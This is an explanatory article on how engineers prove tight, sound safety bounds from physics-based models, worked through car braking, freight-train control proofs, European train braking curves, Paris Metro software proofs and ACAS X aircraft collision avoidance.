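# Engineering domains where physics-based models give tight, verified safety bounds, and how far they extend to AI

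## What is a tight verified bound, and what exactly does it guarantee?

A verified safety bound is a limit on a machine's behaviour that engineers have proved mathematically from a description of how the machine works. It may be a distance within which a braking train stops, or a temperature that a chemical reactor stays below. In a few fields, including rail, aviation, electricity supply and chemical processing, engineers know the governing equations well enough to derive such limits and plan with them. The hard part is deriving a tight limit, one close to what the machine actually does. For example, it is easy to prove that a car with working brakes will stop within 100 kilometres, but that limit is too loose to be useful to traffic engineers.

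*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) points out that most systems that change over time have infinitely many possible states. One failed test can show that such a system is unsafe, but no finite set of tests can show that every state is safe. People therefore use proofs, which can cover every state at once. But a proof covers the states of a mathematical model of the system, and most of the difficulty with verified bounds comes from possible differences between the model and the real system.

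### World model, safety specification, verifier

The world model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and it is what the proof is about. For a braking car, it can consist of just two equations, one for how position changes with speed and one for how speed changes with braking. The safety specification states precisely what must never happen, such as the car passing a stop line. The verifier is the procedure or program that checks that the specification holds in the world model.

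These names come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes building AI systems with safety guarantees out of the three components. The arrangement predates that paper. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure, in which the verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and outputs yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the model in which the property fails.

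The specification needs as much care as the model, because a proof guarantees only the property that was specified. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) verifies rules for wheeled robots under several definitions of safety. Under "passive safety", a robot counts as safe if it is standing still whenever something hits it. A robot can satisfy this and still stop where an oncoming vehicle cannot avoid it, so a correct proof of passive safety does not rule out such a collision. The paper also proves a stricter property that leaves the other vehicle room to brake.

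### One formula and three states of knowledge

A car that travels at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration b needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). At v = 30 m/s (108 km/h), the distance is 450/b metres.

Suppose engineers know that the braking deceleration b lies between 6 and 8 m/s². The true stopping distance is then between 56 and 75 m, and they should plan for 75 m. This is a sound bound, which is a limit that the modelled system can never exceed while the model's assumptions hold. A bound of 60 m would be unsound, because a car with the weakest brakes in the range needs 75 m to stop. The 75 m bound is also tight, meaning that it is close enough to the true worst case for the system still to do its job. A car with the best brakes in the range stops 19 m earlier than planned, but traffic can still flow with that much extra space.

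If engineers know only that b is at least 0.5 m/s², the same formula gives a bound of 900 m. This bound is as sound as the 75 m one, but if the brakes actually deliver between 6 and 8 m/s², it is twelve to sixteen times the distance the car needs. Keeping 900 m behind the car in front would be hardly practical on a city street. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it either rules out nothing or permits no useful action. If engineers know only that b is positive, there is no finite bound, because for any proposed distance, some value of b is small enough for the car to overshoot it.

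Nothing about the proof changed between the three cases. Mitsch and colleagues make this visible, because they left the braking power as a symbol and proved their result for every b greater than zero. Their rule lets a robot accelerate only if its distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where A is the greatest acceleration and ε the longest delay before the controller can act again. The first term is the stopping distance from above. The second covers the worst that can happen during the delay: the robot speeds up for the whole of ε, which costs distance at once and then more distance later, since it has to brake from a higher speed. For the car at 30 m/s with b = 6, A = 2 m/s² and a delay of half a second, it adds about 20 m to the 75. The theorem applies equally to a robot with excellent brakes and to one whose brakes nobody has measured. Knowledge of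 b makes the bound useful, and no proof method supplies it.

### Reachable sets, invariants and hybrid systems

A formula is enough to bound a car's stopping distance, but for most systems the verifier has to reason about a reachable set, which is all the states the system can get to from given starting states, inputs and disturbances. Disturbances are influences the controller does not choose, such as wind, slope or demand, and the proof needs an assumed limit on them, called a disturbance bound. If the road may fall by up to 2 metres in 100, gravity reduces the car's deceleration by about 0.2 m/s², and the worst stopping distance for b = 6 grows from 75 to about 78 m. If the slope has no limit, there is again no bound on the stopping distance.

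Analysts can also work backwards from the dangerous states. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes a common method, which treats the disturbance as an opponent and finds the states from which it could force the system into danger however the controller responds. Keeping the system out of those states allows for the worst case, but it is somewhat conservative because real disturbances, such as wind, aren't chosen to cause harm.

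*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) states that exact reachable sets can be computed only in rare special cases. Verifiers therefore mostly compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behaviour of the model and perhaps some impossible ones. *Divide and Conquer* (Schupp, Nellen and Ábrahám, 2017) explains that the model is safe if the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, but that the result is inconclusive if it contains any, because the model may never reach them. The method of calculation can therefore add slack to the bound, which did not happen in the stopping example. A finer calculation removes some of this slack, but it cannot bring a sound bound below the worst case that the uncertainty in b allows.

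We can avoid tracing out the states by finding an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true however the modelled system evolves. For the braking car, consider the quantity x + v²/(2b), where x is the distance covered since braking began and v is the current speed. If the deceleration never falls below b, the second term shrinks at least as fast as the first grows, so the sum never exceeds its starting value. That value is v²/(2b), with v the speed when braking began, so the car cannot travel further than that. The argument also covers brakes whose force varies from moment to moment, when nobody could write down the exact trajectory in advance.

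A controller complicates matters because it makes decisions at separate moments while the vehicle moves continuously. A model that combines discrete decisions or events with continuous motion is called a hybrid system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) introduces the idea with a bouncing ball. The ball rises and falls under gravity g between bounces. When it hits the ground, its velocity changes instantly from v to −cv, where c, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps. The specification is that a ball starting at height H never goes above H or below the ground.

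The claim that the ball never rises above its starting height H is false without further assumptions, since somebody might throw the ball upwards. Platzer's proof assumes that the ball starts at rest and that gravity points down, and it sets c = 1 to shorten the algebra. The central part of his invariant is 2gx = 2gH − v², where x is now the height of the ball. This equation holds at the start, when x = H and v = 0. It holds during flight because both sides change at the same rate, and it still holds after a bounce because v and −v have the same square. Since v² cannot be negative, x cannot exceed H.

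### From the model to the machine

With c = 1, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, unlike any real ball. Real balls do stay below the height from which they fall, so the conclusion happens to be true of them, but this proof gives no reason to believe it. Platzer adds that renaming the file that contains the verified ball model from "bouncing-ball" to "car" would not make any car safer, even though the proof would still succeed.

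A proof applies to the real system only while its operating assumptions about equipment, surroundings and people hold. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification can show that a model has no faults but not whether the model is realistic, which has to be established separately. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats this as a narrow experimental task. In its approach, engineers prove the property on the model under stated conditions, then check whether those conditions still hold in the experiment, within set tolerances.

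Engineers can also keep checking a system in service with a runtime monitor, which compares live behaviour with the verified model or its limits. If the behaviour departs from the model or exceeds the limits, the monitor switches to a fallback controller, a simple trusted controller that can bring the system to a safe state. Platzer and his colleagues derive such monitors from the safety proof. The monitor for the bouncing ball would correctly raise an alarm for any real ball, because the model's assumption that c = 1 is false.

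### First-principles models and their constants

Engineers call a model "first-principles" when its equations come from established physical laws, such as Newton's laws of motion or the conservation of energy, and not from a curve fitted to past data. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) describes a related classification, in which a white-box model represents the internal mechanisms explicitly, a grey-box model has part of that structure and learns the rest from data, and a black-box model learns only how outputs follow from inputs.

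In practice, even a white-box model depends on facts that physical laws do not supply. Newton's laws give the stopping distance as v²/(2b), but not the value of b, which depends on brake linings, tyres and load. Even where scientists understand the physics well, as *Picard Iteration for Parameter Estimation in Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2024) notes, natural variation and measurement error can leave the parameters substantially uncertain, and sometimes scientists can state only a set in which they lie. Such a set is enough for a sound bound. Physical laws do not supply the starting conditions either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect theory of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans without facts about human cells, which have to come from observation.

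Car brakes show how much must be specified to fix one constant. In a test from 100 km/h, UN Regulation No 13-H requires cars to reach a mean deceleration of at least 6.43 m/s² and to stop within 0.1v + 0.0060v² metres, with v in km/h, which comes to 70 m. The second term, 60 m, is v²/(2b) with b = 6.43 m/s², converted for v in km/h. The first term, 10 m, is the distance the car travels in about a third of a second at its initial speed. These limits apply on a level road with brakes no hotter than 100 °C at the start. After fifteen brake applications, the required deceleration drops to 4.82 m/s² and the permitted distance rises to 90 m.

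For the car at 30 m/s, the braking term alone rises from 70 m with cold brakes to 93 m with hot ones. A 70 m bound proved from the cold-brake figure would be mathematically correct, but a car that meets the regulation could still overshoot it by 23 m when its brakes are hot from descending a mountain pass.

### Absolute and probabilistic guarantees

The bounds so far have been absolute, meaning that no run of the model exceeds them. Mitsch and colleagues, for example, claim that their robots will never collide with a stationary obstacle "as long as the robot fits to the model". Other proofs limit the probability of failure. If brake tests justified the claim that at most one car in a thousand brakes more weakly than 6 m/s², the 75 m bound would hold for a car picked at random with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, but it might not hold for a car with weaker brakes.

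Both kinds can use the same sort of argument. A barrier function assigns a number to every state so that the number would have to cross a certain level for the system to become unsafe. In a model without chance, a proof that the number never crosses that level shows that the modeled system stays safe. For models with random disturbances, *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) describes a version based on Ville's inequality. In its simplest form, the inequality applies to a quantity that is never negative and does not grow on average. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. If every unsafe state scores at least 1 and the system starts in a state that scores 0.001, the chance that it ever becomes unsafe is at most one in a thousand.

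Probability bounds can also be vacuous, a common term in machine learning theory. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a neural network will misclassify new images with a probability below 500 per cent, which is true of any network. Such a bound is informative only if it is below 100 per cent. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) presented what its authors believed were the first explicit numerical bounds below that threshold for deep networks with millions of parameters.

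On their scale for verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues put a proof that the probability of failure is zero at the same level as a sound bound on a nonzero probability. They add that the zero is relative to the world model. They also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, the same proof gives 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world.

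## How can a train be proved to stop in time without braking far too early?

Freight trains need a long distance to stop. *Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains* (Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues, 2013) reports a field test in which a train of 40 cars and four locomotives took 5,051 ft, about 1.5 km, to stop from 50 mph on level track. The study, for the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), concerns positive train control, in which an onboard computer brakes the train if the driver has failed to do so. The computer is given the end of the train's movement authority, the farthest point the signalling system allows the train to reach. A train that passes this point (an overshoot) may hit another train, while stopping well before it (an undershoot) wastes track and time.

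The computer therefore has to predict the stopping distance, and Brosseau and colleagues describe early systems that predicted it too cautiously. These systems warned drivers before the point where they would normally start to brake, and sometimes stopped trains unnecessarily, which can reduce the number of trains a line carries. In simulations of one such algorithm, 99.994 per cent of trains stopped before the target, but 75 per cent stopped excessively early, which the study defines as more than 500 ft short for trains below 30 mph and more than 1,200 ft short for faster ones. The problem has persisted, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Enhanced Automatic Train Control Braking Algorithm Research and Development* (2020) describes another system whose algorithm exceeded its safety objectives in simulations but could make operations less efficient.

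One way to brake later is to accept a little more risk. The project behind the older algorithm required trains to stop before the target with a probability of 99.9995 per cent, but Brosseau and colleagues could find no statistical justification for that figure. In 2007 and 2008, trains on four large US railroads passed the end of their authority 820 times, and 12 accidents followed, or six a year. Brosseau and colleagues estimated that automatic braking with 99.9995 per cent reliability would reduce this to one accident in about 417,000 years, and that 99.5 per cent reliability would still mean only one in 417 years. These estimates assume that drivers miss the onboard display 40 per cent of the time and, when they do, also miss the audible warning 20 per cent of the time. Both rates are hard to quantify.

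Brosseau and colleagues recommended requiring trains to stop before the target in 99.5 per cent of cases. Their improved algorithm cut excessive undershoots from 75 to 8 per cent of simulated stops, but it stopped trains before the target in only 98.9 per cent of them. A mathematical proof can instead show how much of the safety margin a train needs and how much is only slack in the calculation.

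### The forces on a freight train

Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, proved such a bound for the equation that the FRA uses to describe the motion of freight trains:

ma = F_L − F_B − F_G − F_C − F_R.

Here m is the mass of the train and a is its acceleration. F_L is the pull of the locomotives and F_B is the force of the brakes. F_G is the force from the slope, or grade, and is proportional to the train's weight and the average gradient under it. It is negative downhill, where gravity pulls the train forward. F_C is the extra resistance on curves.

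F_R covers the remaining resistance, including air drag. Engineers calculate it from the Davis equation, which has terms for the train's weight, its number of axles, its weight times its speed, and its speed squared. The constants come from experiments, so this white-box model, like the car model above, needs measured numbers.

A freight train's brake force builds up over time. A pipe of compressed air runs through all the cars, and the brakes engage when the pressure in the pipe falls. This fall takes time to travel along the train, so in the FRA model the brake force rises at a constant rate from an initial value to a maximum.

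Earlier proofs about train motion left out at least two of slope, curvature, resistance and the delay in the air brakes. For example, Mitsch, Gario and colleagues assumed flat track and ignored resistance in *Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes*. Ignoring resistance is sound, because resistance makes a real train stop sooner than the model predicts, but ignoring slope is not. A train going downhill needs more distance to stop than the flat-track formula allows, and it may even start rolling again after it has stopped.

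### When the controller has to brake

Kabra and colleagues' controller decides at least once every ε seconds whether to brake. Each time, it calculates how far the train would travel if it accelerated as hard as possible until the next decision and then braked to a standstill. If the distance to the end of the movement authority is greater than this, the train may accelerate or slow down in any way its engine allows. Otherwise the controller brakes.

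Kabra and colleagues give a typical reaction time of about one second, but add that train controllers often keep a decision in force for ten. The difference matters a great deal because a train at 60 mph covers 88 ft in one second and 880 ft in ten.

The simplest version of their stopping distance is

εv + (A + s)ε²/2 + (v + (A + s)ε)²/(2(b − s)),

where v is the current speed, A the greatest acceleration the locomotives can produce, b the deceleration available immediately, and s the acceleration that gravity would cause on the steepest permitted downhill slope. This is the rule for the robots described above, rearranged and with A + s in place of A and b − s in place of b.

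As with the braking car, the proof uses an invariant. The distance left is always at least v²/(2(b − s)), the distance the train needs to brake from its current speed. Braking preserves this condition for the same reason as it does for the car. When the train drives freely, the controller has already checked that there is room for one more interval of acceleration followed by braking, so the invariant still holds at the next decision. Repeating this argument shows that it holds at every later decision.

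Kabra and colleagues checked this argument with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies each step of a proof about a hybrid system. They left the constants as symbols and the track as an unknown function whose slope stays within limits, so a railway can insert its own figures and track map without redoing the proof. The proof also covers every choice the controller permits, so a human driver or unverified software can make the choices while a runtime monitor checks them.

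Solving the equations of motion exactly would give a tighter bound. But resistance depends on speed and speed squared, so the exact solution for speed contains a tangent and an inverse tangent. No algorithm can settle every question about formulas with such functions. Kabra and colleagues therefore use polynomials, because there are algorithms that always give an answer for them, though they can be very slow. Each polynomial has to overestimate the true stopping distance, and it is hard to find one that does so only slightly.

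### Taking out the slack

The simplest bound is sound but makes the train brake far too early, because it assumes the train is always on the steepest slope, the air brakes contribute nothing, and there is no resistance. Kabra and colleagues relax these assumptions one at a time and prove safety after each change.

Kabra and colleagues start with the slope. The controller has a map of the track that gives the current slope, and railways limit how abruptly the slope can change along the track. Given the farthest the train can travel before the next decision, the controller can calculate how steep the track could become in that time. However, that distance depends on the train's speed, which in turn depends on the slope. Kabra and colleagues therefore first calculate a crude maximum speed from the steepest slope, v + (A + s)ε, and use it to get a better bound on the slope. They could repeat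 this to get a better bound on the speed, but each repetition lengthens the proof and improves the bound by less. They treat curve resistance in a similar way.

This refinement applies only to the interval before braking starts. The formula for braking distance still assumes the steepest slope all the way to the stop, so one very steep section increases the calculated braking distance everywhere on the railway unless different parts of the line have different limits.

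The air brakes make a larger difference. Mitsch and colleagues had compared two ways to include them. In the simpler model, the brakes do nothing until the change in pressure has travelled the whole length of the train, and then work at full force. In the more accurate model, which Kabra and colleagues also use, the force builds up gradually. Invented figures show how much is at stake. Suppose that a train is travelling at 20 m/s, that it can slow by 0.1 m/s² without air brakes, and that the air brakes add 0.4 m/s² after ten seconds:

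- If we ignore the air brakes, the bound is 2,000 m.
- If we assume that they start suddenly after ten seconds, it is 556 m.
- If we let them build up steadily over the ten seconds, it is 477 m.

The gradual model makes the proof harder, because distance becomes a cubic function of time while the brake force builds up. The proof also needs separate cases for when the force is still building up, when it has reached its maximum, and when the train stops before it does.

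Resistance needs the most care of the three. The refined controller assumes that resistance stays at its present value until the next decision. This is safe if the train can accelerate, because resistance grows with speed, so the real resistance will be higher than assumed. If the train is losing speed even at full power, as on a steep climb, resistance falls and the calculated distance might be too short. The controller therefore first checks whether the train can accelerate, and if not, uses the bound that ignores resistance.

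To prove that this works, Kabra and colleagues imagine a second train that always has the worst slope and curve the real one could meet. They show that the imaginary train is never slower than the real one, so an upper bound on the imaginary train's speed also applies to the real train. They did all of this design work by hand, although a program checked the result. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) is an attempt to automate such proofs with language models.

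### The simulated tests

Kabra and colleagues compared the final controller with an existing FRA algorithm, which predicts the stop in small time steps. At each step, it estimates the forces and updates the speed and position, until the predicted speed is zero. It then adds a safety offset that grows with speed.

The first test used a train of 75 loaded cars travelling at 60 mph through a trough, where the track changes steadily from a 0.5 per cent descent to a 0.5 per cent climb over 7,000 ft. The train had to stop before a point at 7,910 ft. The FRA's objective at this speed was a stop no more than 1,000 ft short of that point, slightly stricter than the 1,200 ft limit Brosseau and colleagues used later. The second test used a crest, with a 3 per cent climb followed by a 3 per cent descent, and locomotives too weak for the slope.

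| Controller | Trough | Crest, weak locomotives |
|---|---|---|
| Existing algorithm with safety offset | 2,021 ft short | 1,539 ft short |
| Existing algorithm without offset | 9 ft too far | 14 ft too far |
| Verified controller | 332 ft short | 528 ft short |

In the trough, the existing algorithm without its offset overestimated how much the climb would slow the train, which was still moving at about 5 mph when it passed the target. With the offset, the train stopped more than 2,000 ft early. The verified controller started braking 2,542 ft before the target, and the train needed 2,210 ft to stop. Its bound on stopping distance was therefore about 15 per cent longer than the actual distance, compared with 89 per cent for the existing algorithm with its offset.

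These results come from a simulation that uses the same equations as the proof, so they can show how much slack the bound contains but cannot reveal an error in the equations. Kabra and colleagues also chose the target at 7,910 ft because it was difficult for the existing algorithm, which underestimated the stopping distance for 19 of about 400 targets they tried. They set the steepest slope in the verified controller to 0.5 per cent, exactly the steepest slope in the trough. On a railway that also had 3 per cent slopes, this value would have to be set to 3 per cent, and the controller would brake earlier.

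The comparison has a more basic problem, which is that the existing algorithm's safety offset has to cover everything about the train that the computer has no data on, including how well the brakes work, while the verified controller in the simulation had the correct figures. A railway without those figures would have to assume the weakest brakes it considered possible, and the undershoot would grow. The simulated train also braked much harder than the one in the field test at the start of this section. It stopped from 60 mph in less than half the distance the real train needed from 50 mph, which implies an average deceleration about three times as great. So 332 ft is good evidence that the polynomials are tight, but a poor forecast of how early a particular freight train would stop.

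### The conditions of the proof

The theorem assumes that the train starts with its air brakes released and far enough from the end of its movement authority to stop. The slope and the rate at which it changes must stay within their limits, and the controller must be able to act at least once every ε seconds. The model also gives the controller the train's exact position and speed. The proof uses exact arithmetic, but onboard computers round their numbers, and Kabra and colleagues leave the rounding to future work.

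The condition that b is greater than s means that the train must be able to hold itself on the steepest slope before its air brakes have built up any force. If b equals s, the denominator in the braking distance formula is zero, so there is no finite bound. Kabra and colleagues state this condition as an assumption that the locomotives are powerful enough to climb the steepest slope and to keep a stopped train from rolling down it.

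They simulated what happens when this condition fails. A train of 128 vehicles stands on a 3 per cent descent with locomotives too weak to hold it. It starts to roll, and because its stopping point is very close, it passes that point before the air brakes can stop it. No controller that waits for those brakes could prevent this. The crest test breaks the same condition, so although the verified controller stopped the train in time there, the theorem does not guarantee it. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System*, an overview of the project for general readers, describes the controller as a proof of concept and acknowledges gaps between the research and what industry would find useful.

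The single fixed end point is another simplification, because in practice control of a train passes from one sector of the network to the next. *HpC* (2025) models such a handover. The train's current sector sends the next one a request to take over, and both use the same control algorithm, which makes a new decision every second. If the handover fails, the specification requires the train to stop at the end of its current sector.

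### How well can a railway know its brakes?

The missing information about brakes is perhaps the main obstacle to using these bounds. When Brosseau and colleagues stopped the same 90-car train from 30 mph six times on level track, the average distance was 2,409 ft, with a standard deviation of only 10 ft. Stopping distance hardly varies when the train and conditions stay the same. Most of the uncertainty comes from the computer's incomplete information about the cars, their loads and their brakes.

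This suggests that the onboard computer should measure its own train. Brosseau and colleagues developed one function that measures how quickly the change in pressure travels along the train and another that measures how strongly the brakes slow it. The algorithm uses these values instead of cautious assumptions. The researchers also added a fallback that applies the emergency brake if the train is not slowing enough after the first brake application. The first prediction can then be less cautious, because it no longer has to cover the worst-braking train on the network.

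*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses a similar idea in a proof. In its example, brakes of strength B act against an unknown force that varies along the track. If we know only that the force never exceeds F, the train needs up to v²/(2(B − F)) to stop. If observations show that the force is small near the train, and we know how quickly it can change with position, a shorter distance may be enough. For example, at 20 m/s with B = 0.5 m/s² and F = 0.2 m/s², the first bound is 667 m, but 444 m would be enough if the force stayed below 0.05 m/s² throughout the stop. Because the observations are noisy, the smaller limit and the guarantee based on it hold only with some probability.

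### Confidence levels in European braking curves

The European Train Control System (ETCS), a common signalling and train protection standard, makes this kind of probability an explicit setting. An ETCS computer works backwards from the point that the train must not pass and calculates the highest speed at each earlier position from which emergency braking can still stop the train in time. This gives a curve of speed against distance. The computer then moves the point of intervention further back to allow for errors in measured speed and the time the brakes take to build up force. It also calculates earlier curves, which it uses to warn the driver in time to brake normally.

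The shape of the curve depends on the deceleration the railway assumes. For trains with individually determined braking performance, the ETCS specification multiplies the nominal emergency deceleration by a correction factor for dry rails. The factor depends on a confidence level, which the authority responsible for the line chooses from a range of 50 per cent to 99.9999999 per cent. At a level of 99.9 per cent, the train should achieve at least the reduced deceleration in 99.9 per cent of emergency stops on dry rails. Manufacturers supply the factor for each level, based on how much braking performance varies and how often brake components fail.

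Suppose, using invented values, that a train has a nominal deceleration of 1 m/s² and that its factor is 0.9 at a moderate confidence level and 0.75 at a very high one. From 160 km/h on level track, the nominal braking distance is 988 m, and the two factors extend it to 1,097 m and 1,317 m. The formula is v²/(2b) in each case, so the safety margin comes entirely from the choice of b. An authority that demands a higher confidence level gets earlier braking. Brosseau and colleagues made the same trade when they replaced 99.9995 with 99.5 per cent.

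A second factor covers the loss of braking on wet rails, and the authority can decide how much of this loss to include. Neither factor is a good guide to braking on rails more slippery than those in the tests, which have caused some serious overruns. Many locomotive-hauled trains, including freight trains, do not have their own factors, so ETCS converts a standard rating of their brakes into a deceleration and applies corrections set by the authority.

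The margin in an ETCS curve comes partly from mechanics, which are easy to verify, and partly from statistics, whose reliability depends on the quality of the data. This dependence matters most at the highest confidence levels, where a failure rate of one in a billion is far too small to observe in brake tests and has to be calculated from a model of how the components fail.

### Software proofs on Paris Metro line 14

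Even a correct braking curve is useless if the software that calculates it contains a mistake. For line 14 of the Paris Metro, a driverless line that opened in 1998, engineers proved properties of the software itself. They used the B method, in which programmers first write down what the software must do and which conditions must always hold, then add detail in stages until a program can translate the result into ordinary code. Each stage produces proof obligations, statements that someone must prove to show that the more detailed version still does what the earlier one required.

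The operator, RATP, already had reasons to trust such methods. On an earlier project, engineers wrote a mathematical description of finished software and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which they corrected before the system entered service in 1989 (Bonvoisin, 2017, *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*). For line 14, they used B from the start.

*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014) reports that the line 14 software had 86,000 lines of Ada code and 27,800 proof obligations. A computer proved all but 8.1 per cent of these automatically. People had to guide the proofs of the rest, about 2,250 obligations, which took 7.1 person-months. Bonvoisin gives a higher figure of 150,000 lines of Ada, so the two may have counted different things. The software for a later project, the shuttle at Roissy airport, had 158,000 lines, but people had to guide only 3.3 per cent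 of its 43,610 proofs, which took 4.6 person-months.

CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* reports that the train control software first developed with B remained in use when the line was extended. CLEARSY sells the tool that engineers use for these proofs, so it has an interest in reporting success, but more than 25 years of service is a much longer record than any simulation could cover.

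Mentré notes that the engineers verified only the functions relevant to safety, so the proofs do not show that the trains run on time or that the rest of the software works as intended. A more important limit is that the proofs cover only the step from a specification to code. They can show that the software applies the brakes whenever its calculated distance is too short, but whether the brakes then stop the train in that distance depends on the figures for braking performance, the sensors and the equipment on the train. The line 14 engineers dealt with computer hardware separately, by using a processor that detects errors in its own calculations.

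The B proofs for line 14 cover a large program in public service but take the physics as given. Kabra and colleagues' proof for their controller covers the physics in detail, but nobody has shown that it holds for a complete system on a working railway.

The track data sent to an ETCS train also need checking, because a wrong gradient can make the braking curve wrong even if the formula and the software are correct. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a way to check deployed trackside data automatically against rules from the ETCS specifications. It leaves the communication protocol and the motion of trains to other work. One example it cites is a field demonstration by Hansen, Leuschel and others with Thales, in which a computer controlled real trains under a newer form of ETCS by running a formal B model directly. The model responded to each event in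 0.03 to 0.14 seconds, well within the one-second reaction time that Kabra and colleagues consider typical.

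## What has been proved about aircraft collision avoidance, and for which encounters?

A train controller can make a train safe by stopping it before a fixed point, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop and has to avoid another aircraft whose pilot is also making decisions. Pilots and air traffic controllers resolve most conflicts well in advance. Large passenger aircraft also carry a last-resort system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells the pilot to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the TCAS programme in the 1970s and has since led the development of a successor, ACAS X.

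In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out when ACAS X's advice is provably safe for aircraft flying in straight lines. Unlike the train controller that Kabra and colleagues designed around its proof, ACAS X already existed when Jeannin and colleagues began, and its developers had built it to suit pilots and airlines.

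### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The safety specification forbids near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The forbidden space is shaped like a hockey puck, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft thick, centred on the aircraft that carries ACAS X. Engineers call this aircraft the ownship and the other one the intruder.

TCAS applies rules based on the geometry of flight paths, whereas ACAS X uses a precomputed table of scores. To produce the table, the developers described encounters as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends on the current state, the system's choice and chance. The model includes estimated probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. It assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, and a small one to an advisory because pilots who receive too many alerts may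 start to ignore them. A computer then calculated the expected score of each advisory in each situation.

In flight, ACAS X looks up the current positions and speeds in the table, interpolates between the nearest entries and issues the advisory with the best score. It can do this every second. The 16 advisories concern only the climb rate, and range from mild ones such as "do not climb" to "climb at 2,500 ft/min or more". If the pilot doesn't need to act, the output is "clear of conflict". ACAS X also adjusts some scores to allow for things the table leaves out, such as the ground or coordination with the other aircraft's system. The table is so large that some researchers have trained neural networks to replace it.

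An optimised table is not necessarily safe, because its scores depend on estimated probabilities. The penalty on advisories also means that ACAS X sometimes allows slightly more risk to avoid disturbing the pilot. No table could prevent every near mid-air collision, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. Jeannin and colleagues therefore asked in which situations each advisory is certain to work.

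### The straight-line encounter

In the model, the intruder never turns or changes its speed or climb rate. The ownship also keeps its course and horizontal speed, but its pilot can change its climb rate. ACAS X has the exact positions and velocities of both aircraft.

The model assumes that the pilot reacts to an advisory within five seconds, then accelerates up or down at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, it assumes a reaction within three seconds and an acceleration of at least g/3. Jeannin and colleagues accept that assuming straight flight is a restriction, but argue that "most planes, most of the time, fly in straight lines".

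Straight flight also reduces the problem from three dimensions to two, because the intruder's horizontal path relative to the ownship is a straight line. If this line misses the puck, the aircraft cannot have a near mid-air collision at any altitude. If it crosses the puck, only the vertical plane along the line matters.

Suppose ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. Every path that complies is on or above the one that accelerates at exactly g/4 and then climbs at exactly 1,500 ft/min. The advisory is therefore safe however the pilot complies, provided that a puck moving along this lowest path always passes above the intruder or to one side of it. The advisory's safe region is the set of situations in which this condition holds.

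### How early must the advisory come?

Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same altitude, closing at 800 ft/s. ACAS X tells the ownship to climb at 1,500 ft/min, which is 25 ft/s. The pilot flies level for five seconds and then accelerates upwards at g/4, about 8 ft/s². The aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach 25 ft/s and gains 39 ft in that time. After another 2.4 seconds at that rate, it is 100 ft above the intruder, about 10.6 seconds after the instruction.

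By then the aircraft are about 8,400 ft closer together, and they must still be more than 500 ft apart. The advisory therefore has to come when they are at least about 8,900 ft apart. In symbols, the distance is

R + c(δ + H/u + u/(2a)),

where R and H are the 500 ft and 100 ft of the specification, c is the closing speed, δ the delay, u the advised climb rate and a the acceleration. Each second of delay adds 800 ft.

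This calculation optimistically assumes level flight during the delay. Jeannin and colleagues allow for a pilot who accelerates the wrong way at up to g/3 before reacting. In the example, this could leave the aircraft 134 ft below its original altitude after five seconds and descending at 54 ft/s. It would lose another 140 ft before it was climbing at the advised rate, and would be 100 ft above its original altitude only after about 30 seconds. The advisory would then have to come at about 24,300 ft, nearly three times the distance needed with level flight.

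As with the train's brakes, the difference comes from the assumptions, in this case about the pilot. In a longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues also tried an acceleration limit of g/2 during the delay and acknowledged that such behaviour might be unrealistic.

### The proof

Jeannin and colleagues proved that no near mid-air collision can occur in a hybrid system where ACAS X can issue a new advisory whenever the current situation is in that advisory's safe region, and the pilot can respond in any way that complies. They used an earlier version of the program that Kabra and colleagues used. Being in the safe region of the current advisory is an invariant, because an aircraft that follows the advisory stays in the region.

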